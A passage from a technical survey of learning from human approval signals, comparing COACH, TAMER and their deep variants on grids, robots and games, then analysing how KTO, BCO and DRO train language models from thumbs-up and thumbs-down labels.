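MacGlashan and colleagues compared Q-learning, TAMER and COACH in the eight-by-five grid. The learner starts in one corner and has to reach the next corner along the same edge, but the six cells between them are forbidden. A simulated trainer gave one of three kinds of feedback:

- Task feedback was +5 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise.
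- Action feedback was the same, with an extra +1 for each step that matched the best policy.
- Improvement feedback was the exact advantage under the learner's current policy.

They ran each combination 99 times and plotted the median number of steps to the goal. They cut off any episode that reached 1,000 steps.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Best | Sometimes failed | Poor |
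| Action | Poor, avoided finishing | Best, by a small margin | Good |
| Improvement | Mostly poor, with 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, with 29% of runs never improving | Best |

Each learner did best with the feedback it assumes, partly because of how the experiment was designed, so the results with other kinds of feedback are more informative. COACH nearly matched TAMER on action feedback and handled task feedback once it had a trace. But MacGlashan and colleagues added the trace only for task feedback, which required it, so the experiment does not show a single version of COACH handling all three kinds of feedback.

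The test may also be unfair to TAMER. As printed, its update adds $\alpha f$ to the old prediction without first subtracting that prediction from $f$. If the simulation used this rule, the learner kept a running total of feedback, as Policy Shaping does, instead of fitting a regression. MacGlashan and colleagues do not explain why 29% of the TAMER runs never improved. TAMER may have settled too early on the actions with the highest scores. If the resulting policy almost never reaches the goal, no single step changes its prospects much, so exact advantages are close to zero and the learner gains little from them.

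Shah and colleagues made a similar comparison on a ten-by-ten grid in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They tested E-COACH instead of the original COACH and averaged results over ten runs of 150 episodes each. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with reward, policy and advantage feedback. TAMER did badly with reward feedback, as expected of a learner that looks one step ahead, and had difficulty with advantage feedback.

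Shah and colleagues remark that TAMER did well with advantage feedback in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment. The two results may not conflict. If 29% of runs fail completely, the median run can still do well, but a sample of ten would include about three failures, which would lower the average.

The results for Q-learning are harder to reconcile. It did well when Shah and colleagues gave it 1 for each correct action and 0 for each wrong one, but similar feedback made it avoid the goal in the other grid. The difference may come from how the simulations handled feedback after the learner reached the goal, because avoiding the goal brings more reward only if approvals stop there. Shah and colleagues do not describe this part of their simulation.

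### How approval can make TAMER abandon an action

While training the TurtleBot with TAMER, MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that it tended to forget old behaviour after learning something new. They suspected that new feedback was overwriting old predictions, and designed a test to show this. The robot had to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and move forward when it saw only a cylinder.

The trainer first taught the robot to stay still by showing it the ball alone and pressing "good" many times in quick succession, which added up to a large signal. The trainer then taught it to move forward when the cylinder was alone. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single "good" for this, and the robot then moved forward.

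The regression formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot predicts feedback of 2.2 for staying and 2.0 for moving forward, and the trainer presses +1 when it stays. That feedback is 1.2 lower than predicted, so with a step size of 0.2, TAMER lowers the prediction for staying by 0.24 to 1.96. Moving forward now has the higher prediction, even though the trainer approved of staying.

COACH does not compare the trainer's feedback with a prediction, so with a softmax policy and no eligibility trace, any approval, however small, makes the chosen action more likely. This also holds when action scores are weighted sums of features, as on the TurtleBot, but approval may then change the policy in unwanted ways in other situations.

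A long trace can still credit an approval to the wrong action. If the robot has just turned right many times and then moves forward once, an approval meant for the forward move may mostly reinforce turning right. The mistake is about which action the trainer meant, not whether the trainer approved. It would have done no harm in the "stay" test, because the robot was already standing still when the press came.

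TAMER's interpretation is sometimes reasonable. If a trainer normally gives five quick presses for excellent behaviour, a single press may well mean "only fair". COACH can also learn from such differences, but only through repeated trials, because an action that earns less approval than the learner's usual behaviour becomes less likely only on average. Loftin and colleagues doubt that the number of presses reliably measures quality, since extra presses might just express frustration.

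This failure cannot happen when the signal is +1 or −1 and each action in each state has its own prediction. No prediction can rise above 1, so an approval of +1 is never lower than predicted. The failure can happen only if approvals vary in size or if shared features have weights that add up to a prediction above 1.

Trainers who gradually reduce their praise do give approvals of different sizes. Suppose TAMER has learned the advantages for the beginner in the earlier example, +0.85 for the middle action and +1.85 for the best one. Once the learner has improved, the trainer gives the best action only +0.15. With a step size of 0.2, four such presses lower TAMER's prediction for that action to just under 0.85, and the learner switches back to the middle action. A disapproval of −0.85 corrects this at once, but only if the trainer is still watching. COACH would have strengthened the best action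 with each of the four presses.

### What a model of the trainer makes possible

TAMER adapts better than Policy Shaping when a trainer changes their mind. If an action gets ten "goods" and then ten "bads", Policy Shaping counts no net approvals and assigns it a probability of one half. TAMER's prediction falls to about −0.8, because recent presses count for more. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the learner improved, and recommended learning rules that can follow such a change. The virtual-dog experiment is therefore weaker evidence against TAMER than it first appears, because although TAMER cannot represent feedback that depends on the current policy, it can catch up if the policy changes slowly and the trainer keeps responding.

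Feedback on one action can also help TAMER choose among actions it has never tried. In Tetris, where the player fits falling blocks together to complete lines, the possible placements change with every piece. Knox and Stone's learner predicted the trainer's reaction from how each placement would change the board. Nine people trained it after two practice runs, and it cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. None of the four other methods in their comparison cleared more than about five lines by then, although one cleared more than 500,000 per game after 3,000 games. Deep TAMER, a later version, makes its predictions with a deep neural network.

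Both TAMER and COACH can keep acting after the trainer leaves, TAMER by using its predictions and COACH by using its policy. But a COACH policy contains only the probability of each action, while TAMER's predictions estimate how much the trainer would like each action. A learner can use these estimates as feedback for further practice, as in the *GUIDE* experiments and in training language models with reward models. It can also refit its predictions to the trainer's old presses, for example after a programmer adds a new feature, without asking the trainer for more feedback.

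## How well has it worked on robots and in games?

COACH's first test outside a simulated grid was on a TurtleBot robot. MacGlashan and colleagues taught the robot five behaviours, using the same parameters for all five. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach, or at most about 3,600 decisions, including the time to check that it worked.

| Behaviour | What the robot should do | Training | COACH | TAMER |
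|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when it is far, back away when it is near | In one piece | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when it is near, turn away when it is far | In one piece | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Drive to the ball | In one piece | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder | In two parts | Learned | Failed |
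| Cylinder navigation | Drive to the cylinder | With the ball as a lure | Learned | Failed |

To teach "alternate", the trainer put only the ball in front of the robot and taught it to drive up to the ball and then turn away, then did the same with only the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went from one to the other, although the trainer had never taught the full round trip.

The trainer taught the robot to navigate to the cylinder using lure training, a method from animal training. The trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed the +4 button once. The button's long eligibility trace gave credit for turning to face the cylinder, driving towards it and stopping. Because the cylinder was in view for part of the approach, the press would also have strengthened the link between seeing it and making those movements. Afterwards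 the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER failed at "alternate" because it forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and then drifted off course. The "stay" test isolated this same overwriting. TAMER failed with the lure, as MacGlashan and colleagues expected, because it cannot credit a long history of actions. That failure is evidence that a long trace is useful, but only weak evidence about whether a press means an advantage.

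MacGlashan and colleagues designed the TurtleBot's image features by hand to pick out the colours of the two objects at several distances, so the robot did not have to learn visual features itself. One author did the training, and the paper does not report the number of attempts, presses or failures. The study shows that a person can train a real robot this way in minutes, but not how often the training works.

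### What Deep COACH adds

Arumugam and colleagues dropped the hand-built features. Their learner takes as input a Minecraft screen of 84 by 84 colour pixels, or 21,168 numbers. It has to learn from fewer than a hundred feedback presses, far too few to train a large neural network from scratch.

Arumugam and colleagues pretrain an image encoder before the trainer gives any feedback. A program acts at random in the game and collects 10,000 screenshots, and a network called an autoencoder learns to compress each one into 100 numbers and rebuild the picture from them. They then freeze the half that compresses, the encoder, and add a small network that turns the 100 numbers into action probabilities. The trainer's feedback changes only the small network, so there is much less to learn. Freezing also prevents feedback from damaging the encoder, which can then be reused for other tasks in the same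 world. However, an autoencoder keeps whatever helps it rebuild the picture, so it may lose a small object that matters to the trainer.

Replaying windows of feedback lets the learner learn more from each press. A window is a run of up to ten steps that ends with a press. At every step, the learner draws 16 stored windows at random, computes an eligibility trace for each with a decay rate of 0.35, and makes one update from their average. If a trainer gave a hundred presses spread evenly over 500 steps, the learner would use each press about 80 times on average. But it would draw the earliest windows, whose presses are the most likely to be out of date, hundreds of times each, and those from the last fifty steps fewer than ten times each.

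Arumugam and colleagues used strong entropy regularisation, which pushes action probabilities towards being equal, to keep the learner responsive, because trainers who see no effect get frustrated and give up. They set its strength to 1.5. In the earlier example of one approved and one disapproved action, that would hold the better action's probability at about 79%, instead of 88% at a strength of 1.

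Importance weights adjust for changes in the policy since the learner stored an action, by dividing the action's current probability by its recorded one. They are valid only if the learner samples its actions, but Deep COACH always takes the most probable one so that trainers can follow its behaviour. For example, if an action's probability was 0.4 when the learner took it and is 0.8 now, its weight is 2. The correct weight is 0.8, because the learner was certain to take that action. Weighting also can't make up for actions that the learner never takes. The convergence guarantee therefore doesn't explain any success that Deep COACH has.

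### Two tasks in Minecraft

Both tasks took place in a ten-by-ten room with a gold block in the middle. The learner could go forward, turn left or turn right. Arumugam and colleagues slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed so the trainers could keep up. Deep COACH reached satisfactory behaviour in both tasks within 10 to 15 minutes.

In the goal-navigation task, the learner started at a random place and had 200 steps to reach the block. Over five trials, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach it consistently after a few episodes, although Deep TAMER needed many feedback presses before its behaviour changed. The original COACH, which used a linear policy on the same encoder's output, completed some episodes but never became reliable.

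In the other task, the learner had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Arumugam and colleagues ran three trials of 500 steps and tracked the learner's distance from the centre and its angle around it. Deep COACH learned to walk a regular circuit. Deep TAMER kept near the edge but often stopped, and COACH showed little regularity. Deep COACH sometimes cut across the middle after a bad batch of replayed windows, but it almost always recovered within a few updates. In some trials Deep TAMER never recovered from forgetting. It also got stuck turning left and right, because it spreads each press over the previous two seconds and so applied the same judgement to opposite turns.

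Patrolling is hard to express as a reward for being in certain places. If a programmer rewards the learner at each corner and penalises it for crossing the middle, the learner does best by going to one corner and staying there. Rewarding each corner only once per lap would fix this, but the reward would then depend on where the learner has been, which cannot be determined from its current position. A human trainer avoids the problem by judging actions, because a clockwise step along the wall is good wherever it begins. Deep TAMER also learned from human judgements of actions, so this advantage is not specific to COACH.

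In goal navigation, most of the early feedback to Deep COACH was negative, although human trainers usually give more praise than criticism. This may be because an untrained agent does little worth praising, or because the trainers knew how the algorithm worked. The trainers were two of the paper's authors, which is the study's main weakness. They had also tuned the parameters informally for a long time beforehand.

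Five trials and three trials are very few. A method that fails one time in five would still have a 33% chance of succeeding in all five trials, and a 51% chance of succeeding in all three. The tasks were also simple, with three actions in a nearly empty room. Arumugam and colleagues did not claim that most users would succeed, and left that question to later work.

### When other people do the training

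Deep TAMER had a broader test, though it learns through a model of the trainer. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had nine people train it to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images. Each person played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a fresh learner for 15 minutes with roughly 1,000 feedback presses. Six of the nine trained a program that played better than they did. The original TAMER, with a linear model of the same images, learned nothing useful in that time, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game score.

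This result is good evidence that people can judge a game better than they play it. It also depended on the right assumption about how long trainers take to respond. They tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the decisive action, so spreading credit evenly over delays of up to four seconds worked better than concentrating it on shorter ones. A fixed delay of 0.2 seconds, as on the TurtleBot, would have matched most presses to a moment when the ball was already rolling.

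Zhang and colleagues, who developed *GUIDE*, criticise earlier studies of live feedback for using fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers. They recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks or algorithms. Each person continuously rated a learner in three games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek. The learner added each rating to the game's own reward and maximised the total, so it treated the ratings as rewards rather than advantages. It learned directly from the person until a model of the ratings replaced them.

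In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without ratings. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of an adapted version of Deep TAMER. There was little difference in bowling. The comparison with Deep TAMER does not isolate the effect of how feedback is interpreted, because GUIDE also learned from the game's reward, while the adapted version learned from ratings alone.

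That reward may also have protected GUIDE from the loops that trapped Q-learning. Both maze games subtract 1 for every step, and the ratings run from −1 to +1. If the learner adds the two, a step that does not finish the task can never total more than 0, so going in circles cannot build up positive reward. GUIDE's success in these games is therefore weak evidence that approval can safely be treated as reward in a game without such a penalty.

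Trainers differed a good deal. Zhang and colleagues gave them six short cognitive tests, such as mentally rotating shapes, and report that people with higher scores trained better learners. The size of this effect is unclear because the paper gives the correlation as 7.522, and correlations cannot exceed 1.

Ji and Chen reanalysed the same 50 people's ratings and found that trainers often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They think the trainers' expectations rose during training. This fits policy-dependent feedback, but plots of scattered ratings cannot show whether the trainers' standards rose or their attention wandered.

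To keep shifts in a trainer's standard from distorting the reward model, Ji and Chen train it only on comparisons between ratings given within about five seconds of each other. The standard hardly changes in that time, so it cancels out of the comparison, much as a baseline cancels out of the policy gradient. The reward model takes over when the person leaves. With the 15 trainers who scored highest on the cognitive tests, this method beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Ji and Chen then had the models of all 50 people vote on each comparison, and this version did best in every game.

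None of these experiments tested COACH or Deep COACH with untrained trainers. The closest is Suhr and Artzi's instruction-following game, in which the policy learns directly from players' presses, but between rounds of games and not while people play.

### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Recent robot studies mostly use human judgement to improve a policy that already works. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies and concluded that feedback alone does not produce good behaviour, and that robots often need training in simulation first. The TurtleBot did learn simple tasks from feedback alone, but that work predates the period the review covers, which begins in 2020. Ten of the 20 reviewed studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants.

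One direct method trains robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an operator watches the arm and takes over when it gets into trouble. The software marks the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and the others as desirable. A modified form of KTO then trains the policy on these labels without a separate reward model. The operator never explicitly judges an action, though, and the labelled failures make up only a quarter of each training batch. The rest consists of expert demonstrations and the operator's corrections.

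In simulation, average success over four tasks rose from 40.5% to 48%, compared with about 44% for ordinary KTO. Plain imitation of the demonstrations and interaction data gave 39%. This suggests that the "undesirable" labels helped, although the KTO methods also keep the policy close to its starting point, which could explain some of the difference. On a real robot arm fitting a square onto a stick, successes rose from 13 to 17 out of 20, which could be luck. Across this task and three harder versions of it, they rose from 25 to 45 out of 80, which is much less likely to be luck.

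Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, also train a vision-language-action model. Their signal is a yes-or-no advantage, which they compute instead of asking a person for it. People label whole attempts by their outcome and sometimes take over to correct mistakes. A learned value function predicts how far the robot is from success, and the software uses this prediction to mark each action as an improvement or not. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions with this mark as an extra input, so that the robot can later run with the input set to "improvement". In effect, the value function is a critic that judges the robot's actions, as the human trainer does in COACH.

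The robots made espresso for 13 hours without a break and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These jobs are far harder than the TurtleBot's, but the policy had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Amin and colleagues also had a technical reason to avoid the policy gradient. COACH's update requires the probability of an action, which their policy does not readily give because it produces movements by flow matching.

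Other researchers ask people for more than "good" or "bad". *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses cues such as "more to the left". A feedback model learns from the cues and adjusts the robot's proposed actions in every second episode, while ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy on the task's own reward. In tests with simulated trainers, it took five times as many good-or-bad labels as cues to get the same benefit in a billiards game, and almost ten times as many in robot navigation. The cue "left" rules out about half of all headings, while "bad" rules out only one heading and its neighbours.

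In a test with real feedback, the authors gave 500 cues in under 40 minutes. A policy trained in simulation with those cues then guided a four-legged ANYmal robot through real obstacle courses with few collisions. Giving ten times as many good-or-bad labels at the same pace would take more than six hours. The good-or-bad labels in this comparison also went through a learned model, so the result is about how much information each label carries and does not test updating the policy directly from labels.

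The timing of feedback also affects its quality. Coroiu and colleagues had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality beside a robot and give a thumbs up or down on whether it kept its distance. The software prompted 21 of them at regular points, and the other 23 responded whenever they liked. Prompting produced more judgements, about nine per person instead of five, but 93% of them were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones. The volunteered judgements much more closely matched how safe people later said they had felt. The prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have invited approval. No robot learned from these judgements, so their effect on a policy is unknown. COACH can wait for people to volunteer a judgement, so it does not need prompts.

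## How do language models learn from thumbs up and thumbs down?

Many chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each reply. We can read these as an approval signal by treating the user's prompt as the state and the model's whole reply as a single action, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The episode ends with the reply, so there are no later presses to add up, and the loops that kept Q-learning from its goal cannot occur. However, this makes credit coarser, because a thumbs-down on a long reply counts against all of it, including the parts that were right.

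A robot's trainer judges what the robot is doing now, but developers of language models usually collect labels first and then train on a fixed set of replies, some of which another model may have written. This is called offline training, while online training uses new replies from the current policy. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that thumbs up and thumbs down are worth learning from because ordinary users produce them in large numbers. Comparisons between two replies generally come from paid raters and get harder to make as models improve.

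### Using +1 and −1 as rewards

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method, learns from such comparisons without a separate reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and it measures both against the reference model, the frozen copy from which training starts. Write $u$ for the log-ratio of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$u=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

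DPO then minimises $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(u_{\text{preferred}}-u_{\text{rejected}})\big)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how soon the loss flattens as the gap between $u_{\text{preferred}}$ and $u_{\text{rejected}}$ grows.

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training needs the comparisons. They adapted PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a policy gradient algorithm that normally trains on fresh replies scored by a reward model. Their version used stored replies, with a reward of +1 for every preferred reply and −1 for every rejected one. It treated each token as an action and computed the advantage by subtracting a baseline from the reward. The baseline was a small network's prediction of the reward from the text so far. The algorithm gave no further incentive to raise a token's probability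 once it reached four times its value under the reference model, or to lower it once it fell to a quarter of that value.

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare the models' replies with good replies from the dataset. Offline PPO matched DPO on six of the models but did significantly worse on the largest. Four of the six ties are not very informative, because neither method improved much on supervised fine-tuning (ordinary training to imitate good replies) in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The ties at 12 and 13 billion parameters are more informative. The researchers also found offline PPO unstable and sensitive to its settings.

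### Why plain signed updates break down on stored replies

The limits on each change matter because the simplest rule has none. That rule multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ by the label, as COACH does with a press. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* works out what the rule maximises on a fixed dataset, where $\mu(y)$ is the share of the data that each reply makes up:

$$\sum_{\text{good }y}\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)-\sum_{\text{bad }y}\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

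The first sum reaches its maximum when the policy produces the good replies in the same proportions as the data. The second term has no maximum, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep increasing the total indefinitely by making a single bad reply less and less likely.

The same thing happens when a robot's learner replays old disapprovals. Training on fresh replies prevents this. If the probability of a bad reply falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, the reply appears a hundred times less often in fresh data, and the average push against it becomes about 95 times weaker. In stored data it appears as often as before, so the push doesn't fade, and the model's output can eventually degenerate.

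In an experiment with Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the plain rule made the model substantially worse at school mathematics problems as its policy moved away from the one that had produced the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* addresses this by weighting bad replies by the capped probability ratio that Suhr and Artzi use, while giving good replies their full weight. Suhr and Artzi apply the ratio to approvals too, which slows learning from a good reply that is still rare. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) sorts the remedies into those that limit the size of the policy's steps and those that weight the examples. KTO uses a single curve to limit the steps and weight the examples.

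### The KTO loss, term by term

KTO needs a prompt, one reply and a label of desirable or undesirable. Its loss for one example is

$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D-\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(u-z_0)\big) & \text{if the reply is desirable,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U-\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-u)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable.}\end{cases}$$

The log-ratio $u$ measures how much more probable the reply has become since training began, so it starts at 0 for every reply. It can easily reach values that look large. For example, a 250-token reply has $u=50$ once each token is about 22% more probable.

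The reference point $z_0$ is the average log-ratio of the replies that the current policy would write to the same prompt. This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is never negative. Because generating replies to measure it would be slow, Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt in a small batch with the reply to another prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and use 0 if the average is negative. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

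The logistic curve turns the distance from the reference point into a value between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ makes it flatten sooner. The class weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of label counts. If a fraction $q$ of people approve of a reply, the pushes in its favour outweigh those against it when $\lambda_D q>\lambda_U(1-q)$, which means

$$q>\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}.$$

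With equal weights, a reply therefore needs the approval of more than half.

KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, respond less to each further unit, and typically weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO keeps the reference point and the diminishing response, but by default it sets both class weights to 1 and so doesn't weigh losses more heavily. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable replies between one and one and a half times the total weight of undesirable ones. They also concede that people almost certainly don't judge text as they judge gambles for money, so prospect theory is weak evidence that KTO's formula describes how people rate replies.

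### Diminishing returns without a trainer

Differentiating the loss gives the update. With $z=u-z_0$, the learner changes its parameters in proportion to

$$\pm\,\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

with a plus sign for desirable replies and a minus sign for undesirable ones. This has the form of COACH's update, with the expression in front of the gradient in place of the press. At the start of training $z$ is 0 for every reply, so every label has the same strength, and KTO's first step is exactly the plain signed update. The two rules separate as the policy moves.

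With $\beta=0.1$, a reply at the reference point has a strength proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For a reply 50 units above it, $\sigma(5)$ is about 0.9933, so the strength is proportional to 0.9933 × 0.0067, or about 0.00665, which is roughly 1/38 as much.

| Distance from the reference point, in either direction | Strength of the push, relative to a reply at the reference point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
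| 10 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.027 |

KTO builds in the diminishing returns that COACH relies on the trainer to provide. The person gives a reply one fixed label, and the curve reduces that label's effect as the model adopts the reply. The curve also weakens disapproval, so a bad reply's label has only 1/38 of its original effect once the reply has fallen 50 units below the reference point.

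The imitation is imperfect because the curve flattens in both directions. A desirable reply that is 50 units below the reference point also gets 1/38 of the full push, although the model most needs to learn this kind of reply and a trainer who reported advantages would praise it most. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend this by arguing that such an example may be mislabeled. They accept that the model may also fail to learn difficult but correct examples, and suggest countering this with a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. KTO's taper also depends only on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, whereas an advantage depends on what else the policy would have done.

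The reference point resembles a baseline, because both are averages under the current policy that the learner subtracts from a score. But subtracting a baseline from the reward can reverse an update. KTO subtracts the reference point from a log-ratio inside the curve, so a thumbs-up always pushes the reply's probability up, and the reference point changes only the size of the push. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the reference point makes the model learn what exactly is good about a reply, because a blunt increase would raise $u$ and $z_0$ together and bring no gain. That effect can only be indirect, since the learner treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes each update.

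In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) train diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a reply in parallel. Estimating the usual reference point for these models takes too much computation, so they subtract the average score of the replies in the batch instead. They argue that this reduces noise and keeps scores on the steep part of the curve. An automatic judge preferred the trained model to the original about 66% of the time on one dataset and 62% on another, so the exact definition of the reference point may not be critical.

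### What the first experiments found

In the clearest comparison in the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues start from one fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters and train for a single pass through UltraFeedback, a set of synthetic preferences. For KTO, they split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable reply. GSM8K tests mathematical word problems, and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

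| Training | GSM8K (%) | BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one reply per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with $-\log\sigma$ as the loss | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line for the curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |

With one reply per prompt, the model trains on half as much data and never on both replies from a comparison, yet it still outperforms DPO on both tests. In another experiment, the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable replies, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones, and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model still did better than with DPO on the full data. By the formula above, that weight would make a reply more likely with only 7% approval, which is reasonable here only because most of the approvals were discarded.

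In the last row of the table, a straight line replaces KTO's curve. Every label then keeps its full strength however far the policy moves, as in the plain rule for signed updates, and training has the same instability. BBH accuracy collapses to 6.1%, but the same model scored slightly above DPO on GSM8K. The taper can therefore be essential, though these results don't show that removing it ruins a model's abilities in general.

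In 214 comparisons for each method, human judges preferred KTO's replies to those in a dataset of conversations 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for DPO's. DPO did better on TydiQA, a question-answering test, scoring 36.5 to KTO's 31.2. All these labels came from preference data, where a reply counts as desirable because it beat another reply. That is not quite the same as a user liking a reply unprompted, so the experiments show that KTO can learn from binary labels but not how well it learns from real users' thumbs up and thumbs down.

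### Two relatives

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train the policy as if it were a classifier that predicts thumbs. Their method, BCO, sets the predicted probability of a thumbs-up to $\sigma(\beta u-\delta)$ and uses the standard loss for classifiers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. They justify this by a link to DPO. For any numbers $a$ and $b$,

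$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})=1+e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-a}+e^{-b}>1+e^{-(a+b)}.$$

Taking logarithms, with $a=\beta u_{\text{good}}-\delta$ and $b=\delta-\beta u_{\text{bad}}$, shows that the classifier's total loss on a good reply and a bad one is always larger than DPO's loss on the pair. Reducing the classifier's loss therefore lowers the upper limit on DPO's loss, even though the model never sees the replies as a pair. To narrow the gap between the two losses, Jung and colleagues set the shift $\delta$ halfway between the average $\beta u$ of liked replies and that of disliked ones.

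The argument assumes that liked and disliked replies answer the same mixture of prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up will concern writing and most thumbs-down will concern code. BCO corrects for this by weighting each thumbs-down by

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{up}\mid x)}{P(\text{down}\mid x)},$$

which a small classifier estimates from the prompt. If 20% of the labels on coding prompts are thumbs-up, each thumbs-down there counts a quarter as much as a thumbs-up.

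Weighting replies by their advantages would give the same ratio. If a fraction $p$ of the replies to a prompt earn +1 and the rest −1, the average is $2p-1$, so a liked reply has an advantage of $2(1-p)$ and a disliked one has $-2p$. For $p=0.2$ these are +1.6 and −0.4. When most replies to a prompt are disliked, a disliked reply is only slightly worse than average, so it should count for little. BCO's weight thus has part of the effect of a baseline for each prompt.

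Jung and colleagues simulated thumbs up and thumbs down by treating a helpfulness score of 5 as "up" and any lower score as "down". A small model trained with the plain classifier loss beat GPT-3.5's replies 12.2% of the time. Adding only the shift raised this to 13.8%, adding only the weights raised it to 14.8%, and adding both raised it to 16.2%. KTO did not improve the same small model on two of the three datasets.

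Richemond and colleagues learn the baseline outright in Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO). Suppose the aim is to maximise the average reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a reply with reward $r$, the best policy then satisfies

$$r(x,y)-V(x)=\tau u,\qquad V(x)=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\tau}\big].$$

DRO trains one network for the policy and another for $V$, and minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the first equation, so every label has a finite target. With rewards of +1 and −1 and $\tau=1$, if half the reference model's replies to a prompt are good, $V$ is 0.43, and each good reply should become 1.76 times as probable and each bad one 0.24 times as probable. If 90% are already good, $V$ is 0.91, and each good reply should become only about 9% more probable. Praise for what the model usually does well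 therefore has little effect, just as it would if the labels were advantages.

A baseline does not cancel on stored data, so a wrong $V$ changes the direction of learning. When Richemond and colleagues used one value for a whole batch, a judge preferred the trained model to the starting model 72.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% when they used a separate value for each prompt.

All these rules multiply $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ by some number, and they differ only in that number:

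| Rule | After a thumbs-up | After a thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Plain signed update | $1$ | $-1$ |
| KTO | $\lambda_D\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\sigma(-\beta z)$ | $-\lambda_U\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\sigma(-\beta z)$ |
| BCO | $\beta\,\sigma(\delta-\beta u)$ | $-w(x)\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta u-\delta)$ |
| DRO (up to scale) | $1-V(x)-\tau u$ | $-1-V(x)-\tau u$ |

When a disliked reply has become very unlikely, KTO and BCO gradually stop lowering its probability, while DRO starts raising it again once it has fallen past its target. The three methods also treat a liked reply differently when it has become much less likely than it was at the start of training. KTO almost stops raising its probability, BCO keeps raising it at nearly full strength, and DRO pushes it up harder the further it has fallen. Which is best depends on how often such labels are mistakes.

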